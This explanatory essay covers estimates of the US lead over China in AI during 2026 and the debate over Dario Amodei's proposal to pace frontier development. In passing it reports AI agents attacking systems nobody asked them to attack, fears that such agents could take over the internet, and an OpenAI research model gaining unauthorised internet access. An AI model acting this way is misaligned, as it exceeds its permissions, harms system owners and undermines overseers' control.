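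The H20 episode comes closest to testing Jervis's models, and it fits neither well. After Washington made a concession, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips, rather than softening its position or demanding better ones. Beijing might have responded differently if Lutnick had not described the sale as a way to keep China dependent.

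## The American lead over China and the 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that American AI companies slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Both positions depend on how big the lead is, and estimates range from about six weeks to ten months.

### From test scores to months

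In ChinaTalk's view, the research group Epoch AI has done the most thorough work on the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The blogger scaling01 explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score on that benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50 percent when C equals D. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once, so a model can be rated without a score on every benchmark, and a high score on an easy benchmark does little to raise its rating.

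One way to measure the lead in months is to count how long a Chinese model took to reach an American model's score. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 at its release in December 2024. DeepSeek's best model scored 141.8 the following May, and an Alibaba model scored 145.3 on July 25, 2025, seven months after o1. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American.

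These figures are imprecise. The plausible range for Alibaba's model ran from 141.9 to 148.4, so it may not have matched o1. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a three-point error changes the estimated gap by about two and a half months.

The gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Epoch AI separately compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. In 2026 the open models were only four months behind on average, but that amounted to 8 points. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is also about 8 points. The two comparisons cover different models, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that the gap in months can shrink even when the gap in ability doesn't.

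Release dates may understate the lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026. For this reason, a ChinaTalk article adds two months, a personal estimate, to Epoch AI's figure, for a lead of about nine months.

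### Why other measures disagree

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and many people thought China had caught up with the United States. On an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found K3 about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's index, using a provisional score that scaling01 calculated, it was about five months behind. Agent tasks and short programming tasks made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index's weight, and the index did not adjust for test difficulty. K3 was strong at programming, but on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it did worse than an American model seven months older.

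The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, who found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

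Two other estimates concern open models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports one by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla's technology chief called its report partly advocacy.

| Estimate | Months behind | Basis |
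| --- | --- | --- |
| scaling01 | 1.5 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Mozilla | 4.4 | Length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete |
| AI Security Institute | 4–7 | Chinese open models against earlier closed ones |
| scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index |
| Tveit Ihle | 4–6 | Public tests |
| Epoch AI | 7 | Average since 2023 |
| Tveit Ihle | 8–10 | Private tests |
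| ChinaTalk | 9 | Epoch AI's average plus two months for unreleased models |

Most of these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. An official deciding whether to slow down would also want to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, which can be much longer. scaling01 used the trend on Epoch AI's index to predict that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. This forecast assumes that Chinese progress follows its earlier trend.

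By late November 2026, the gap seemed to be growing again. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one at 65. It also reported that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so the figures do not show how much of the growth was real.

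### What computing power implies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how far behind China should be, given the difference in computing power. According to ChinaTalk's summary, IFP calculated from past improvements in models that the leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

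A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two more doublings, or four times as many chips, and the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes it the same way. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's average.

Other reasonable inputs give quite different answers, which makes the agreement less reassuring. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, equates ten times the computing power with one to two years. On that basis, 16 times would correspond to 14 to 29 months, and distillation would have to explain much more. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. In IFP's terms,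 that ratio of about five implies a lead of only eight months and leaves very little for distillation to explain. IFP's comparison is probably the better one because laboratories rather than countries train models, but a government that pooled its country's chips could change that.

There is some direct evidence that distillation works. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model that learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. But one small model's improvement is a weak basis for estimating, in months, the effect of distillation on a whole country's AI industry.

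ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories gain more than 6.5 months from following American ones, because distillation is only one of the ways to follow. Followers can also buy training data for much less a few months after American companies paid full price, read about methods that have already worked, or benefit from theft. Simply knowing that something is possible helps too. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

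### A lead that never feels large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, argued in December 2026 that these numbers do little to change how Americans feel about the race. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to get further ahead before it could be comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead was enough, and the policies she saw suggested to her that no lead would ever seem large enough.

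Qian thinks people who accept that Chinese models are behind still expect China to win because of its other strengths. She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle, and considers most of them misleading:

- *Talent.* Some well-known researchers have returned to China. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
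- *Electricity.* China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- *Data.* Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies rarely share their own data. Progress also depends less on raw text than it used to. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about 5 percent of their computing power on later stages of training in early 2024, and a projected 55 percent by late 2026.
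- *Adoption.* If China is better at putting AI to use, a slowdown could cost the United States the only advantage it has. Qian replies that many such claims mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements.

Her case is strongest on electricity and data. The figure on talent covers only people who had already left China, and 80,000 Hours says more of the top researchers who study in China are staying there to work. As Klaassen and McDonald argue, adoption could matter a great deal to a country's economy and army even if it does nothing to improve the country's best model. Electricity may not matter in a slowdown of a few months, but it could in one of several years if China learned to make better chips in the meantime.

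The polling fits her claim that people's sense of the race no longer matches the measurements. In Pew's June 2026 survey, three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was. Some of those who chose China may have been thinking of robots or factories, so they weren't necessarily wrong about everything.

The best reply to Qian is that a lead of several months is real but could disappear quickly. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The AI Security Institute's estimate of open models' lag fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven by July 2026. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis trend, scaling01 found, but never on Epoch AI's index.

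Sacks's record weakens his argument somewhat. As 80,000 Hours points out, he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in the White House, which seems inconsistent with believing that every month counts. He may have thought that selling chips would keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. Before the next Chinese release, someone could at least ask people who worry about the lead how large it would have to be to justify a slowdown. If their answer went up every time the United States reached it, Qian would be right.

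### The proposals and the reactions

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development, which means slowing it so that safety work can keep up. On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for joining them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

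Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
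3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He also said that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limit resembles the "significant lead" clause in Anthropic's safety policy, except that the lead is between countries rather than companies.

A country that slows down alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose the lead is seven months and China continues at full speed. If American companies worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, and China would catch up after 14 months. The American companies would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would have gained seven extra months for safety work. At 80 percent of full speed, the lead would last 35 months,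 but the extra time would again be seven months.

A seven-month lead can't provide the extra year or two Amodei wanted. That would take either a bigger lead or China's cooperation, and he asked for both. He called for tighter chip controls and action against smuggling and distillation, which he thought would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. The 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hoped for would be about enough.

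Several rivals agreed with him in public. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Agreeing also committed them to little, since most of the plan would not bind anyone until the government acted.

The next day, reporters asked Trump about the idea at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by Monday he was calling the fears "a hoax". He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they wanted rules to hold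 back newer competitors, and that they feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Trump gave two reasons for refusing, and either would have been enough. If the dangers are a hoax, slowing down is pointless even without a rival. But his government had acted on a danger it believed in. In June 2026, it used export control law to block Anthropic's two newest models for a couple of weeks because officials feared people could get around the safeguards against hacking. The American lead over China was no larger then. This suggests that the administration's view of a particular risk can matter more than its view of the race.

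Beijing objected for the opposite reason. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. In Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of the Global Times coverage, a Chinese technology commentator pointed out that Amodei wanted both to slow China down and to have its cooperation. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes a Fudan University scholar as saying that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing advantage.

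The charge of containment has some basis, since Amodei openly proposed to widen America's lead over China. He could answer that only a bigger lead makes it possible to slow down. But a Chinese official who accepted this argument would be helping to make China's position permanently worse in return for a promise of American restraint, when Trump had just refused to restrain anyone. Washington thought the slowdown proposed in the essay would help China, while Beijing thought the restrictions would hold it back.

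Trump opposed slowing down but accepted some safeguards. On September 29, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He had called the fears a hoax 15 days earlier.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also pace frontier development and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Under one suggestion, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produced two such models a year and did nothing useful while it waited, it would lose four to six months a year, which is most of the American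 lead over China. The actual loss would be smaller because other research would continue.

Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company can pull others towards better safety practice but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company doesn't need to race for the lead to set a good example, because, as Amodei concedes, it can do so from second place.

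### What the companies' pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down a little in 2026 without waiting for a law. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was taking a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then cut off live internet access for its frontier training and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

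On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment first. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

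Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and three days is little more than 1 percent of it. The forecast therefore supports the view that leaders can take this kind of caution and stay ahead, but mainly because it slows them down so little. Most of the progress continues if researchers can keep running experiments on the same chips.

A short pause can still improve safety even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities. Fixing a hole in a company's security, for example, may take only three weeks. But a short pause can't provide the long period of research that Amodei thinks alignment needs.

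American companies were still well ahead on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, after both of OpenAI's pauses, but this is weak evidence of how much pausing sets a company back. If a company's score on Epoch AI's index normally rises 14 points a year, an 11-day pause would leave it about 0.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week pause 1.6 points lower. Both differences are within the usual margin of error, so a company could pause several times before outsiders could measure the effect.

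The pauses are also weak evidence that a comfortable lead makes companies careful. OpenAI stopped in September because something had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is closer to a free choice by a leading company, but Amodei presented it as a demonstration of his commitment to the laws he was proposing, so it also had a political use.

### If American companies slowed down much more

ChinaTalk concluded from two scenarios that an American slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead over China than most people think. It used the scenarios to test the common assumption that China would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead.

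In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the government limits what goes into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a substantial part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of computing power delays progress less than one might expect.

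The table gives an example based on IFP's figures. It shows the American lead, in months, after companies have adjusted to the limit. It assumes that each doubling of computing power is worth three and a quarter months and that China's supply stays the same.

| Computing power American companies use | Distillation still recovers 6.5 months | Distillation recovers half the gap | Distillation recovers nothing |
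| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Half | 3.3 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| A quarter | 0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

The lead American companies would have after cutting their computing power depends more on distillation than on the size of the cut. If distillation stopped completely, they could give up three quarters of their computing power and keep the lead they have today. If it continued to be worth 6.5 months, the same cut would wipe out the lead.

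Distillation also creates a problem for ChinaTalk's argument, because supporters of a slowdown can't fully count on both a bigger American lead and a China that slows down too. Chinese laboratories will slow down when American ones do only if they depend on the American ones. One analogy compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. If American defences against distillation keep working as well as Anthropic says they have so far, the American lead will grow, but Chinese progress will depend much less on American progress. A slowdown would then use up the lead almost as fast as if the two were independent.

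Some Chinese companies are already trying to depend less on other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, banned its AI division from distilling them. According to a Chinese news outlet, he said copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly ever get ahead. According to another report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. If more companies followed ByteDance, they would probably fall further behind at first and be harder to hold back later.

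The calculation also assumes that China can't get many more chips. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, so Washington has a lot of influence over the supply. But using that influence could hurt the United States. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Beijing could respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that American data centres rely on Chinese components.

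A limit on using AI to automate research is harder to evaluate. If automation doubled the pace of progress and only Chinese companies used it, they would gain a month on their American rivals every month and close a seven-month gap in seven months. They would first need models good enough to automate research, which gives the United States some time, but perhaps only as much as its current lead.

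In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back for longer to test it. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by following American ones closely. If American companies kept their models private for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese competitors.

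The delay would not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, so it would do little about Amodei's fear that AI is improving too fast to control. It would help most with dangers that begin when the public gets a model, such as criminals using it for cyberattacks. The model that got onto the internet at OpenAI in September was a research model the company had never released.

Holding models back would also make the American lead look smaller than it was. With a six-month delay, a seven-month gap in release dates would at first shrink to about one month, even if the best American models were just as far ahead. Something similar may have happened in July 2026. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models over legal uncertainty. Sacks cited K3 that month as evidence that the United States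 should not slow down. If scaling01 is right, the apparent lag he was citing was partly a result of American caution.
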